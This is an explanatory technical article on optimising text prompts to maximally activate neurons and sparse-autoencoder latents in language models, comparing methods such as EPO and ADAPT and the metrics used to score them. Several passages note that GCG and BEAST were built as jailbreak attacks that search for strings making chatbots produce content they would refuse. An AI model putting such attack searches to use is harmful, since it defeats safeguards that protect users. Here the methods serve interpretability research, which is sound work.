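# Evaluating feature visualisation for language models: how well optimised prompts activate a target feature

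## Features, activations and the search for prompts that trigger them

Feature visualisation is a way to find out what the parts of a neural network respond to. A researcher picks one internal quantity, such as the output of a single neuron, and searches for an input that makes it as large as possible. The resulting input is a clue to what that part of the network does. Researchers developed the technique on networks that classify images, where the search produces a picture. With a language model, the search produces a short text prompt, and it is much harder because words, unlike pixel colours, cannot be changed by small degrees. Results with text were inconsistent until 2024. Algorithms published since then differ in how they search for a prompt and how strongly they favour readable text.

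### Tokens, activations and latents

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the result. The model adds each step's output to the token's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

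Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. A neuron is one entry of the vector inside the feed-forward step, and its activation at a token is the value of that entry when the model processes that token. A twelve-token prompt therefore gives twelve activations for each neuron. In a model that predicts the next token, attention doesn't use later tokens, so each activation depends only on its own token and those before it.

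Neurons make awkward objects of study, because many of them are polysemantic: one neuron may respond to several kinds of input that have nothing to do with each other. The usual explanation is that a model represents more properties of text than it has dimensions, and so packs them along directions that overlap and do not line up with single neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling these directions apart again. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $f(h)$, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from that as well as it can:

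$$f(h) = g(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,f(h) + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $f(h)$ is a latent. Latent $i$ has activation $f_i(h) = g(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$, where $w_i$ is its row of the encoder matrix and $b_i$ is its offset. This roughly measures how far $h$ points in the direction $w_i$, and $g$ sets small values to zero. Some SAEs keep only the $K$ largest entries. Others use JumpReLU, which zeroes everything below a positive threshold and leaves larger values unchanged.

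Training pushes $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ and most entries of $f(h)$ towards zero. Rai and colleagues point out that without the pressure towards zero, the encoder could memorise $h$, since $f(h)$ has more entries than $h$. Under that pressure, the SAE must describe each activation with a small set of latents, and the hope is that each latent then stands for one thing. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) describes three latents in an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One fires in passages about the Marvel films, another on words like "bit" and "little", and another on text about magnets. Some latents are less clear, since sparsity makes a clear meaning more likely but does not guarantee it. How to measure the quality of an SAE's latents is still an open problem.

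Rai and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a person can understand, such as "animal" or "pet" for the token "dog". In work on feature visualisation, it more often means the internal quantity under study, such as a neuron, a latent or some other direction in activation space, whether or not anyone knows what it responds to. The second sense is more useful for judging a search, because one can measure a neuron's activation without a theory of what the neuron represents.

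### Reading a feature from a corpus

The standard way to interpret a feature, which needs no optimisation, is to run the model over a large collection of text, record the feature's activation at every token, and read the passages with the highest peak activations. If the twenty strongest passages all mention magnets, the feature probably has to do with magnets. A person or another language model can then write the description. For many SAEs, the website Neuronpedia already publishes top examples and statistics for each latent.

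The size of the collection matters. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) took the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, as reference texts for neurons in Pythia-12B, an open language model. Running a model over that much text takes a lot of compute, but a researcher can record thousands of features in the same pass, so the compute per feature is small.

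A corpus search can only return text that the corpus contains. The researcher sees which of these texts activate the feature most strongly, but then has to guess which part of each text causes the activation.

### From images to text

The alternative is to construct the input. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, gave the best-known account of how to do this for image networks, and they credit the core idea to work by Erhan and colleagues from 2009. The procedure starts from an image of random noise $x$. Because the network is differentiable, one can compute how the chosen activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and then move all the pixels a little in the direction that helps:

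$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation and $\eta$ a small step size. After many steps the noise turns into a picture with a high activation.

In this basic form, the method does not work very well even on images. It mostly produces high-frequency noise that excites the neuron, much like the adversarial examples that image classifiers mislabel. Olah and colleagues therefore spend a large part of their article on regularisation, meaning any constraint that keeps the image natural. They describe a spectrum from no constraint, which produces adversarial patterns, to a constraint so strong that the method amounts to picking images from a dataset, which reintroduces the dataset's accidental correlations. Every method for text has also had to settle how strongly to constrain the prompt.

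Feature visualisation is harder for text than for images because words are discrete. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to apply it to BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. They observe that a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there is nothing between the words "green" and "red". One might run gradient ascent on embeddings, which are continuous, but it can end at a vector far from the embedding of any real token. Replacing that vector with the nearest token's embedding may then make the activation fall sharply.

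Bäuerle and Wexler used a compromise, the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which Nina Poerner, Benjamin Roth and Hinrich Schütze had already tried in 2018 on smaller models, with what Thompson and colleagues call moderate success. At each position the model receives a weighted mixture of all the token embeddings, with the weights

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z / T)$$

Gradient ascent adjusts the numbers $z$. At a high temperature $T$, each position can mix many tokens. As $T$ falls, the weights concentrate until each position holds effectively one token and the mixture becomes text.

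On BERT the results were erratic, even though every run began from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most. One successful run raised a neuron's activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but other runs ended below their starting activation. The success rate improved when the search could change only one word, and it was then possible to try the entire vocabulary and find out why runs failed. In one case the best token was "hands". The mixture gave it very little weight early on, and once the temperature had fallen the optimiser could no longer switch to it. The remaining choices were the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles", which activated the neuron only weakly. In another case the neuron responded strongly to "for" but hardly at all to the tokens with the closest embeddings, which gave gradient ascent little guidance towards "for".

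Bäuerle and Wexler also used the same procedure for an easier task, recovering a sentence from the activations of a whole layer. They started from random text and optimised it to reproduce those activations. This worked comparatively well, and best in the early layers, so the procedure itself was probably sound. A whole layer carries information about every word of the sentence, while a single neuron may barely activate until the right word is in place.

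### Greedy coordinate gradient

Progress came in 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack on chatbots that searches for strings that make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. Every prompt GCG considers is a sequence of real tokens. It uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then tests some of them. The version suited to feature visualisation works as follows.

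1. Start from some prompt, often random tokens. Write each token as a one-hot vector, which is a row of zeros as long as the vocabulary with a single 1 at the token's own place. Multiplying this row by the embedding matrix gives the same embedding as the usual lookup, but a multiplication has a derivative and a lookup does not.
2. Run the model forwards and then backwards to get the gradient of the feature's activation with respect to every entry of every one-hot vector. The result is a table with one row per position in the prompt and one column per vocabulary token.
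3. In each row, keep the $k$ tokens with the most promising gradients.
4. Build a batch of trial prompts. Each one replaces a single token of the current prompt, at a random position, with a random choice from that position's shortlist.
5. Run the model on all the trial prompts, keep the one with the highest activation, and go back to step 2.

The table in step 2 estimates the effect of a swap. If $e_{i,v}$ is the entry for token $v$ at position $i$, and $t_i$ is the token now standing there, then

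$$f(t_{i \to v}) - f(t) \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{i,v}} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{i,t_i}}$$

This is a linear approximation to a highly nonlinear function, and swapping one token for another is a large step, so the approximation can be inaccurate. The trial runs in step 5 are therefore needed to measure the true activation of a real text.

A 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow 600,000 single-token swaps. The shortlist cuts these to about 6,000 when $k = 512$, a common setting, and a typical run tries 32 of them per iteration for each prompt it maintains.

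To turn a jailbreak attack into feature visualisation, one only has to replace its target, the probability of a harmful answer, with an internal activation. Cardoso and colleagues remark that a successful jailbreak can justify hours of computing because it works in many contexts, whereas every feature needs its own search, so each search has to be quick. They therefore exclude methods that fine-tune a model or rely on many calls to a large commercial one.

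Two properties of GCG shaped later methods. First, nothing in the procedure favours readable text, and its prompts are usually a jumble of languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments. Second, it is greedy, meaning that at each step it takes the best single swap it has tried. It can therefore reach a local optimum, a prompt that no single swap improves even though a very different prompt would score far higher. Most of the mechanisms in the later methods are designed to avoid or escape local optima.

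### Beam search

BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack), which Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues published in 2024, also as an attack method, does not use gradients. It uses beam search, an old technique for exploring a tree of possibilities without visiting all of it. This description omits the parts of BEAST that only matter for attacks. The method builds prompts from left to right, holding $k_1$ unfinished prompts, called the beam, at each step. For each of them, it samples $k_2$ possible next tokens from the model's own predictions and appends them, which gives $k_1 k_2$ longer prompts. It keeps the $k_1$ prompts with the highest activation and repeats until they have the desired length. Cardoso and colleagues use a beam of 128 prompts and 32 continuations for each in their experiments, so each step selects from 4,096 candidates.

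BEAST is fast because it needs no backward passes, and a single forward pass gives both the activation of a candidate and the probabilities from which to sample the next token. Its prompts also stay close to plausible text without an explicit penalty, because it only appends tokens to which the model assigns high probability. This restriction limits it when the trigger is a token that rarely follows the preceding text.

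BEAST's more basic weakness is that it never revises tokens it has already added. Cardoso and colleagues measure a latent's activation at the last token of the prompt, so each appended token changes where the activation is measured. They give the hypothetical case of a latent that fires only on the token "foo". A search that can only append will keep adding "foo", when it might do better to keep a single "foo" at the end and improve the words before it.

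### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) is the method that Thompson and colleagues introduced, and they designed it for feature visualisation from the start. (They prefer the word "dreaming", on the grounds that there is nothing visual about a prompt.) Fluent language occupies a tiny part of the space of token sequences, so a search for activation alone will nearly always end up outside it. EPO therefore scores a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens with two terms:

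$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big)$$

Here $f(t)$ is the activation of the target feature, $m(t_{\le i})$ is the language model's probability distribution over the next token given the first $i$ tokens, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which for one actual token is minus the logarithm of the probability it received. The sum divided by $n$ is the average cross-entropy per token. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between activation and cross-entropy. At $\lambda = 1$, raising the activation by one improves the objective as much as lowering the average cross-entropy by one.

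The target can be any quantity that has a gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors, including neurons, SAE latents, output logits and arbitrary directions in the residual stream. The model used to measure fluency can differ from the model under study, provided the two share a vocabulary. Thompson and colleagues report that a larger fluency model produces prompts that are easier for people to understand, but for simplicity they used Pythia-12B in both roles in the published experiments.

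Researchers can't know the right $\lambda$ in advance, because it depends on how readable a prompt they want and on the sort of text in which the feature activates. EPO therefore runs with many values at once. It keeps a population of $M$ prompts, one for each of $M$ fluency weights. In every iteration it computes gradients as in GCG, but with the fluency term included, and produces $r$ children from each prompt by swapping single tokens. It then pools all $Mr$ children and, for each fluency weight, selects the child that scores best under that weight. A child of the most fluent prompt can be selected for the lowest fluency weight, which favours activation most, and one child can be selected for several weights. When Thompson and colleagues allowed each child to be selected only once, the search performed substantially worse. GCG is the special case with a single prompt and $\lambda = 0$.

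The prompts that come out trace a Pareto frontier, which is the set of prompts that no other prompt found beats on both activation and fluency. For neuron 0 in layer 2 of Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues printed all eight prompts on the frontier of one run. Applying the formula to those eight gives a feel for what the weight does:

| Fluency weight $\lambda$ | Best of the eight prompts | Activation | Average surprise | Score |
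|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting | −0.05 | 3.7 | −37.5 |
| 1 | HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In | 4.71 | 6.3 | −1.6 |
| 0.1 | OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent | 6.71 | 12.0 | 5.5 |

At the strictest weight, the formula gives the highest score to a nearly grammatical text that does not activate the neuron at all, and at the loosest, to a string that nobody would write. The researcher looks at the results across the whole range and then decides which trade-off between natural text and activation is the most informative.

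EPO also restarts at regular intervals to avoid getting stuck in local optima. At each restart, it picks a fluency weight at random, keeps the prompt that scores best under that weight and discards the rest of the population. The frontier is much worse immediately afterwards because it consists of one prompt, but ten iterations later it is typically better everywhere than it was before the restart. The published settings are 12-token prompts with random starting tokens, eight fluency weights between 0.1 and 10, 32 children per prompt, 300 iterations and a restart every 30. A run with these settings tries 76,800 prompts, which took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds on one GPU.

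Restarts may not help when an important word consists of two tokens. Replacing either token alone leaves half a word, which sharply increases surprise and may not raise activation enough to compensate. Replacing both at once might improve both terms, but EPO changes one token at a time, so it never evaluates that prompt. Later versions can also insert or delete tokens, or draw a replacement from the model's own predictions (a "logit-swap"). The version that Cardoso and colleagues ran has these extra moves and lets the prompt length vary between 8 and 15 tokens, so the name "EPO" does not always refer to exactly the same procedure.

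### EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) keep EPO's search but periodically interrupt it to rewrite many tokens at once. They reason that improving a good prompt often takes several coordinated changes, each of which would look bad on its own.

EPO-Assist uses a large language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite prompts. Every 50 iterations, GPT-4o receives the current prompts, ranked by activation, and is asked to write new ones that might activate the feature strongly. Some should be grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts so far, at least one should closely mirror the very best, and the rest should test different ideas about what triggers the feature. The new prompts then join the population and compete with the existing ones. In this role, GPT-4o gets no description of the feature and no corpus examples, so it can infer the trigger only from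 prompts that the gradient search has found.

EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model trained to restore masked tokens anywhere in a text. LLaDA can fill a gap using the words on both sides of it, unlike a model that only continues a text. Every 15 iterations, the procedure measures the feature's activation at each token and freezes the quarter of tokens with the highest values. It freezes each remaining token with a probability of one in four, to preserve some grammatical structure, and LLaDA rewrites the rest. In a prompt of 36 tokens, the length Graham and colleagues use for SAE latents, nine tokens stay because of their activation, about seven stay by chance and LLaDA rewrites about twenty.

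Inpainting only works when the target can be divided among tokens. An SAE latent meets this condition because it has an activation at every token. The probability of a particular next word exists only at the end of the text and provides no separate value for each earlier word, so Graham and colleagues left inpainting out of the part of their benchmark that uses targets of this kind.

### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, combines beam search with GCG. They had noticed that GCG's result depends heavily on the starting prompt and can vary widely even between runs from the same prompt. ADAPT addresses these two problems separately.

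The method first runs a beam search to find good starting prompts. Unlike BEAST, this search can also insert a token in the middle of a prompt, which avoids the pile of "foo"s. It runs several independent beams in parallel, three in the published configuration, and passes the best prompts each beam found at any stage to the main loop. Some of these prompts may be shorter than the target length of ten tokens, and the main loop can lengthen them by inserting tokens.

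The main loop then runs for 25 iterations. At each one, a coin toss decides whether ADAPT produces new candidates with swaps from GCG's gradient shortlist or with logit-swaps, which draw replacement tokens from the model's own predictions. Logit-swaps provide a second source of candidates because the gradient can miss tokens that would help. They also take less compute, since they need no backward pass, so ADAPT keeps a larger population for those iterations.

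Each prompt belongs to the group of the beam it came from, and each group is guaranteed to keep its two best prompts, even if another group's are better. The remaining places go to the candidates from any group that have improved most on their own group's previous best, up to a cap on how many places each group may hold. This is meant to stop the whole population from turning into minor variations of one prompt, which Cardoso and colleagues think happens in EPO. A useful side effect is that a single run returns several prompts for the same latent, descended from different beams.

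Fluency comes late. ADAPT subtracts a penalty whose weight follows an S-shaped curve over the iterations $t$:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{max}}{1 + \exp(-s\,(t - t_{mid}))}$$

The weight on the fluency penalty is close to zero at first, rises fastest at iteration $t_{mid}$ and levels off at $\lambda_{max}$, with $s$ setting how abrupt the rise is. The early search therefore optimises almost entirely for activation, and the pressure towards ordinary text increases once there are promising prompts to refine. The user can also set a threshold of average surprise below which a prompt is not penalised. Fluency affects which prompts survive the search, but when the loop ends, ADAPT ignores the penalty and returns the surviving prompt with the highest activation.

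### Why search for a prompt at all

Corpus search is simple and always returns real text. The most convincing reason to optimise prompts instead is that they can reach triggers that a corpus rarely or never contains. Neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B responds to phrases that introduce an example, such as "for example" and "i.e.". EPO found that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates it, and that combined forms like "ie for example" activate it strongly. Thompson and colleagues think some of these prompts are nearly impossible to find in training data. They are still informative, because if two phrases with the same function produce a higher activation together than either does alone, the model probably detects them separately and adds the results.

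Another argument for optimisation is that it can separate concepts that usually occur together. Suppose that nearly all the passages on some topic in a corpus are in French. A feature's top examples will then look the same whether it responds to the topic or to the language, and reading more of them will not show which. Optimisation does not favour properties that contribute nothing to the activation, so a strongly activating prompt on the same topic in English would suggest that the feature responds to the topic. *Feature Visualization* makes this case for images, and Cardoso and colleagues repeat it for text. Cardoso and colleagues also say that optimisation gives causal grounding, because it constructs inputs that cause the activation. That seems slightly too strong, since a passage from a corpus causes the activation just as much when the model processes it. Optimisation adds the freedom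 to leave out whatever does not affect the activation. A fluency penalty reduces that freedom, because it pulls the prompt towards the kinds of text most common in the model's training data, including the correlations in that text.

A search takes about the same time for every feature, so the total time grows in proportion to the number of features, whereas a corpus pass takes a large amount of compute that stays the same however many features one records. Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds for a single run. That is fast for one latent, but covering all of the roughly 16,000 latents in one of the SAEs they worked with would take a single graphics processor about fifteen days, and that SAE covers one layer out of 26. Optimisation therefore makes most sense for somebody who has a few features to look into, or a direction that no public database covers. It is also easy to apply to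 unusual targets. For example, Cardoso and colleagues searched for a prompt that would activate the Marvel latent and the magnet latent together, and got one containing "Stark magnet", after Tony Stark, the hero of the Iron Man films.

All of this assumes that the search has found a prompt that brings the feature close to its maximum activation, but the output does not show whether it has. Every method here returns a prompt and its activation, however badly the run went. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $2 \times 10^{56}$ possible twelve-token prompts, and a run of EPO tries fewer than a hundred thousand of them, so nobody can check the result against the true maximum. The activation is also hard to interpret by itself because features differ in scale, and a value of 5 may be extraordinary for one neuron and routine for another. A gibberish prompt with a modest activation could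 mean that the search got stuck, that the feature is hard to activate, or that the feature really responds to gibberish.

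## Turning an activation into a score

The scale of a feature's activations tends to vary with its layer. Cardoso and colleagues plotted the top dataset activation of the first fifty latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and it is typically much higher in the later layers. If they had averaged raw activations over all the latents they tested, the late layers would have largely determined the result. To compare two methods, a researcher has to choose which number to read from the model, how to relate it to a reference value, and how to combine the results for many features. The same set of prompts can support opposite rankings depending on these choices.

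### Before or after the nonlinearity

The activation of SAE latent $i$ is $g(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$, so the score at a token could be the dot product $w_i \cdot h$, the pre-activation $w_i \cdot h + b_i$, or the output of $g$. With JumpReLU, the pre-activation and the output are equal whenever the latent is active. When the latent is off, the output is always zero, but the pre-activation still shows how close the prompt came to activating it. This makes the pre-activation a useful target for a gradient search, since the output's gradient is zero when the latent is off. It is a poor score, though, because it gives different values, such as −2 and −20, to prompts that both leave the latent off.

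The bare dot product causes more trouble. It is convenient because any direction in activation space has one, but some published EPO results for SAE latents are dot products without the SAE's bias or scaling. Neuronpedia's values include both, so the two are not comparable. Suppose a latent has a bias of −10 and its top dataset example has an activation of 40, which corresponds to a dot product of 50. An optimised prompt with a dot product of 45 has an activation of 35, which is lower than the top dataset example's. Dividing 45 by Neuronpedia's 40 gives 1.125, which wrongly suggests that the prompt's activation is higher. A mismatch of scale has a similar effect. Graham and colleagues mention that the Gemma Scope SAEs they use, a public set for Gemma 2, were trained on inputs normalised to unit mean squared norm. If an SAE needs rescaled inputs but is given raw ones, every dot product is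 wrong by the same factor.

Two of the prompts that Thompson and colleagues list have slightly negative neuron activations, −0.05 and −0.11, which mean that the neuron is practically off. Activations can be negative even after the nonlinearity because Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smooth function that dips to about −0.17 before it flattens out at zero.

Many newer models, including Gemma and Llama, have gated neurons, for which a large negative value can matter as much as a large positive one. The neuron computes two dot products with the incoming vector, passes one of them (the gate) through a nonlinearity, and multiplies the results:

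$$a = g(w_{gate} \cdot h)\,(w_{in} \cdot h)$$

Each dot product can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations of signs. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting such neurons, reports that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions. If the gate is strongly positive and the other dot product is strongly negative, the output is a large negative number, so a search for the highest activation moves away from texts that produce this combination. To cover such a neuron, one has to search for its minimum activation as well as its maximum and score the two searches separately.

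### Which token to read

The published comparisons reduce the $n$ activations of an $n$-token prompt to one number in different ways:

$$a_{last} = f_i(h_n), \qquad a_{max} = \max_{j} f_i(h_j), \qquad a_{mean} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_i(h_j)$$

Cardoso and colleagues use the activation on the last token as the score. Graham and colleagues use the highest activation on any token for their main results and repeat the experiment with the average over the whole text.

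For a given prompt, $a_{last}$ can never exceed $a_{max}$. However, later tokens don't affect an activation, so cutting the prompt off right after its strongest token gives a prompt of the same length or shorter whose $a_{last}$ equals the original $a_{max}$. The choice between the two matters more during the search. If the method reads only the last token, the activation at a good trigger in the middle of the prompt doesn't count towards the score until the search moves the trigger to the end.

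Averaging activations over tokens can rank prompts differently from taking the maximum. Suppose two ten-token prompts target the same latent. The first produces an activation of 40 at one token and zero elsewhere, so its maximum is 40 and its average is 4. The second produces an activation of 12 at every token, so its maximum and average are both 12. For a latent that fires on the word "bit", the first prompt is surely the better visualisation, but the average makes more sense for a latent that stays active through whole passages about Marvel films. The average also falls when a prompt includes ordinary words that make the trigger readable but don't activate the latent.

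Graham and colleagues found that the maximum activation suited their setup better than the average, partly because Neuronpedia's examples are the texts with the highest maximum activation, and many of them have a low average. The methods also rank differently when scored by average activation.

The choice of token becomes a real restriction when one prompt has to activate two latents. Cardoso and colleagues score such prompts with

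$$\left( f_i^{\,0.1} + f_j^{\,0.1} \right)^{10}$$

which strongly favours balance. Two activations of 10 give a score of 10,240, activations of 19 and 1 give about 4,970, and activations of 20 and 0 give only 20. A plain sum would rate all three pairs equally. Since both activations come from the last token, two latents that each fire on a narrow set of words may have no prompt that satisfies both. Cardoso and colleagues succeeded with pairs in which one latent was narrow and the other responded to a broad context. If they had read each latent at its own strongest token, a prompt could have scored well by putting one trigger after the other, without the two ever being active together.

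### Activation ratio

Most comparisons relate the optimised prompt to real text. Let $m_1 \ge m_2 \ge \dots$ be the feature's activations on its strongest dataset examples and $a$ its activation on the optimised prompt. The activation ratio that Cardoso and colleagues use is

$$R = \frac{a}{m_1}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the optimised prompt activates the latent as strongly as the best text in the corpus, and a ratio of 0.5 means half as strongly. The ratio is easy to understand and puts latents from different layers on a common scale.

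A ratio of two activations is meaningful only if zero activation has a clear meaning. An SAE latent is off at zero, so it makes sense to say that one prompt produces half the activation of another. Ratios don't make sense in this way for an arbitrary direction in the residual stream, because the dot product with it can be positive or negative and zero has no special meaning.

For the same reason, even leaving the SAE's bias out of both numbers changes the ratio. In the earlier example, the correct ratio is 35/40, or 0.875, but the ratio of the dot products is 45/50, or 0.9. This error is much smaller than the one from mixing the two kinds of number, but it is larger for latents with a large bias and a low activation.

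### Activation rank

Cardoso and colleagues also report the place that an optimised prompt would take among the 15 strongest dataset examples:

$$\text{rank}(a) = 1 + \#\{k \le 15 : m_k > a\}$$

A prompt's rank is one more than the number of examples, out of 15, that activate the feature more strongly, so ranks run from 1 to 16. Duplicate examples are removed before ranking because web text contains many copies of the same passages. If six copies of one passage headed the list, a prompt just below them would have rank 7 even though only one distinct text had activated the feature more strongly.

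The rank depends only on order, so omitting the bias from every activation doesn't affect it. However, it ignores distances. If a latent's 15 strongest examples all lie between 39 and 40, an optimised prompt with an activation of 38.9 has an excellent ratio of 0.97 but the worst possible rank. If a latent has one example at 40 and the others at 20 or below, a prompt at 21 has rank 2, although its ratio is only 0.53. The rank is also bounded at both ends, so it cannot distinguish a prompt that narrowly exceeds the corpus maximum from one that doubles it, or a prompt that falls just below the weakest example from one that does not activate the latent at all.

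Cardoso and colleagues count a search as a success if its prompt has "a rank greater than 5", but they almost certainly mean a rank better than 5, or perhaps 5 and better. Taken literally, the rule would count a prompt as a failure if it activated the latent more strongly than all 15 dataset examples, and as a success if it activated the latent less strongly than any of them. Their results also fit only the non-literal reading. ADAPT reaches a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, and they report many latents on which only ADAPT succeeds and hardly any on which only GCG does. The literal rule should produce the opposite pattern. They call the cut-off arbitrary and do not report how the shares would change with a cut-off of 1 or 10.

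### The z-score against random prompts

For their experiments with residual-stream directions, Thompson and colleagues compared prompts with random strings instead of real text. They drew 50 random vectors $v$ in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and searched for prompts that align the residual stream with them. They first standardised the residual stream $x_L$ at layer $L$, so that the alignment of a prompt $t$ is

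$$a = \left( \frac{x_L(t) - \mu_{x_L}}{\sigma_{x_L}} \right)^{T} v$$

Some vectors are much easier to align with than others. To remove that variation, they measured the alignment of 1,024 prompts made of uniformly random tokens, took the mean $\mu_{random}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{random}$ separately for each vector and layer, and converted every alignment into a z-score:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu_{random}}{\sigma_{random}}$$

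A z-score of 7 means the prompt's activation is seven standard deviations above the average for random strings. Adding a constant to every activation or rescaling them all leaves the z-score unchanged, because the constant cancels in the numerator and the scale factor cancels in the fraction. The z-score therefore suits directions without a natural zero.

A high z-score shows only that the search did far better than chance, because random strings are a weak baseline. Thompson and colleagues therefore scanned 100 million tokens of the Pile for the real text with the highest activation and scored it on the same scale. To illustrate EPO's efficiency, they remark that a random search would need around a trillion draws to reach 7.5 standard deviations. For an exact normal distribution the figure is closer to thirty trillion, but neither estimate is very reliable, because 1,024 prompts cannot show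 whether alignments follow a normal distribution that far from the mean.

The z-score would work badly for SAE latents, which are off most of the time, because it would depend mostly on how many of the random prompts happened to activate the latent. Suppose a latent is active on one of the 1,024 random prompts, with an activation of 5. The standard deviation is then about 0.156, and an optimised prompt with an activation of 40 gets a z-score of 256. If two of the random prompts had reached 5, the same optimised prompt would get 181. If none had activated the latent, the standard deviation would be zero and the z-score undefined.

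### The size of the corpus

Both the ratio and the rank depend on the size of the corpus searched. Adding text can raise the corpus's top activation but cannot lower it, so the same optimised prompt's ratio either falls or stays the same. Its rank also either worsens or stays the same.

Published reference values come from corpora of very different sizes. Some EPO results for latents in GPT-2 use top examples from about 3 million tokens, while Thompson and colleagues searched 500 million tokens for their neurons. Cardoso and colleagues take their examples from Neuronpedia and do not report how many tokens those examples were drawn from.

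For example, suppose a latent has an activation of 20 on fairly common text and 40 on a phrase that occurs once in 50 million tokens. A corpus of 3 million tokens has about a 6% chance of containing the phrase, so the top dataset activation will probably be 20. A corpus of 500 million tokens should contain it about ten times, so the top activation will almost certainly be 40. An optimised prompt with an activation of 30 then has a ratio of 1.5 against the small corpus and 0.75 against the large one. A researcher using the small corpus would conclude that the prompt activates the latent more than any real text does, while the large corpus would show that the search had missed the strongest trigger.

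A ratio above 1 may therefore only mean that the corpus was small. In the same example, an ordinary passage containing the rare phrase would have a ratio of 2 against the small corpus without any optimisation. The effect is largest for latents with rare triggers, for which optimisation also seems most worthwhile. If a latent responds to something that occurs on every page, 3 million tokens may already come close to the maximum for natural text, and another 497 million will add little.

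### Combining features

Once every feature has a score, one still has to decide which method did better overall. The most familiar choice is the mean. Cardoso and colleagues plot the mean activation ratio for each layer, and Graham and colleagues give means of a similar normalised activation. The main alternative is the win rate, for which one counts the features on which method A reaches a higher activation than method B:

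$$W(A, B) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[ a_i^{A} > a_i^{B} \right]$$

The two can disagree. Here is an invented example with three latents and two methods:

| Latent | Top dataset activation | Method A | Method B | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 38 | 42 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 6 | 4.00 | 1.20 |

Method B is ahead on two latents of the three, but A did spectacularly well on the third. The verdict depends on the statistic:

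| Statistic | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 1.24 | 0.98 |
| Median ratio | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Latents on which it beats the corpus | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Latents on which it beats the other method | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Both means favour A, and the other three statistics favour B. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Cardoso and colleagues use to check whether ADAPT's advantage over GCG could be due to chance, favours neither. The test ranks the differences between two methods by size, then compares the total rank in each direction. B's two leads have ranks 1 and 2, and A's single lead has rank 3, so the totals are equal.

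The right statistic depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who will run a method once, on one latent, mostly cares how often it does well, so the win rate or the median is more useful. Someone looking for triggers that no corpus contains may care more about A's activation of 20 on latent 3, where the corpus maximum is 5, provided that the result is real. The mean ratio is the least safe of these to report alone, because a low reference value can inflate it. If a larger corpus raised the top activation of latent 3 from 5 to 16, A's mean ratio would fall from 1.82 to 0.90, which would put it below the corpus instead of well above it, even though A's prompts had not changed.

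The win rate avoids this problem because it compares the two methods directly, without using the reference value. The geometric mean is almost as robust. A's geometric mean is 1.26 times B's whatever the top dataset activations are, because they cancel when one mean is divided by the other. But it fails if a method gets even one activation of zero, because that makes the whole product zero.

A single outlier affects the mean less when there are more latents, but it can still shift it. Cardoso and colleagues tested 81 latents per layer, so one latent with a ratio of 10 instead of 1 raises its layer's mean by 0.11. The effect is larger in ContextBench's results for average activation. Across the best EPO prompts for each of 94 latents, the mean normalised score is 17.6 and the median is 4.1. The highest score, 651, accounts for nearly 40% of the mean.

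Win rates count a lead of 0.1% the same as a lead of 100%, so they don't show whether the better method is much better. They also don't show whether either method did well, because a method can win on most latents when both have done badly. With three or more methods, win rates can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each on two latents out of three.

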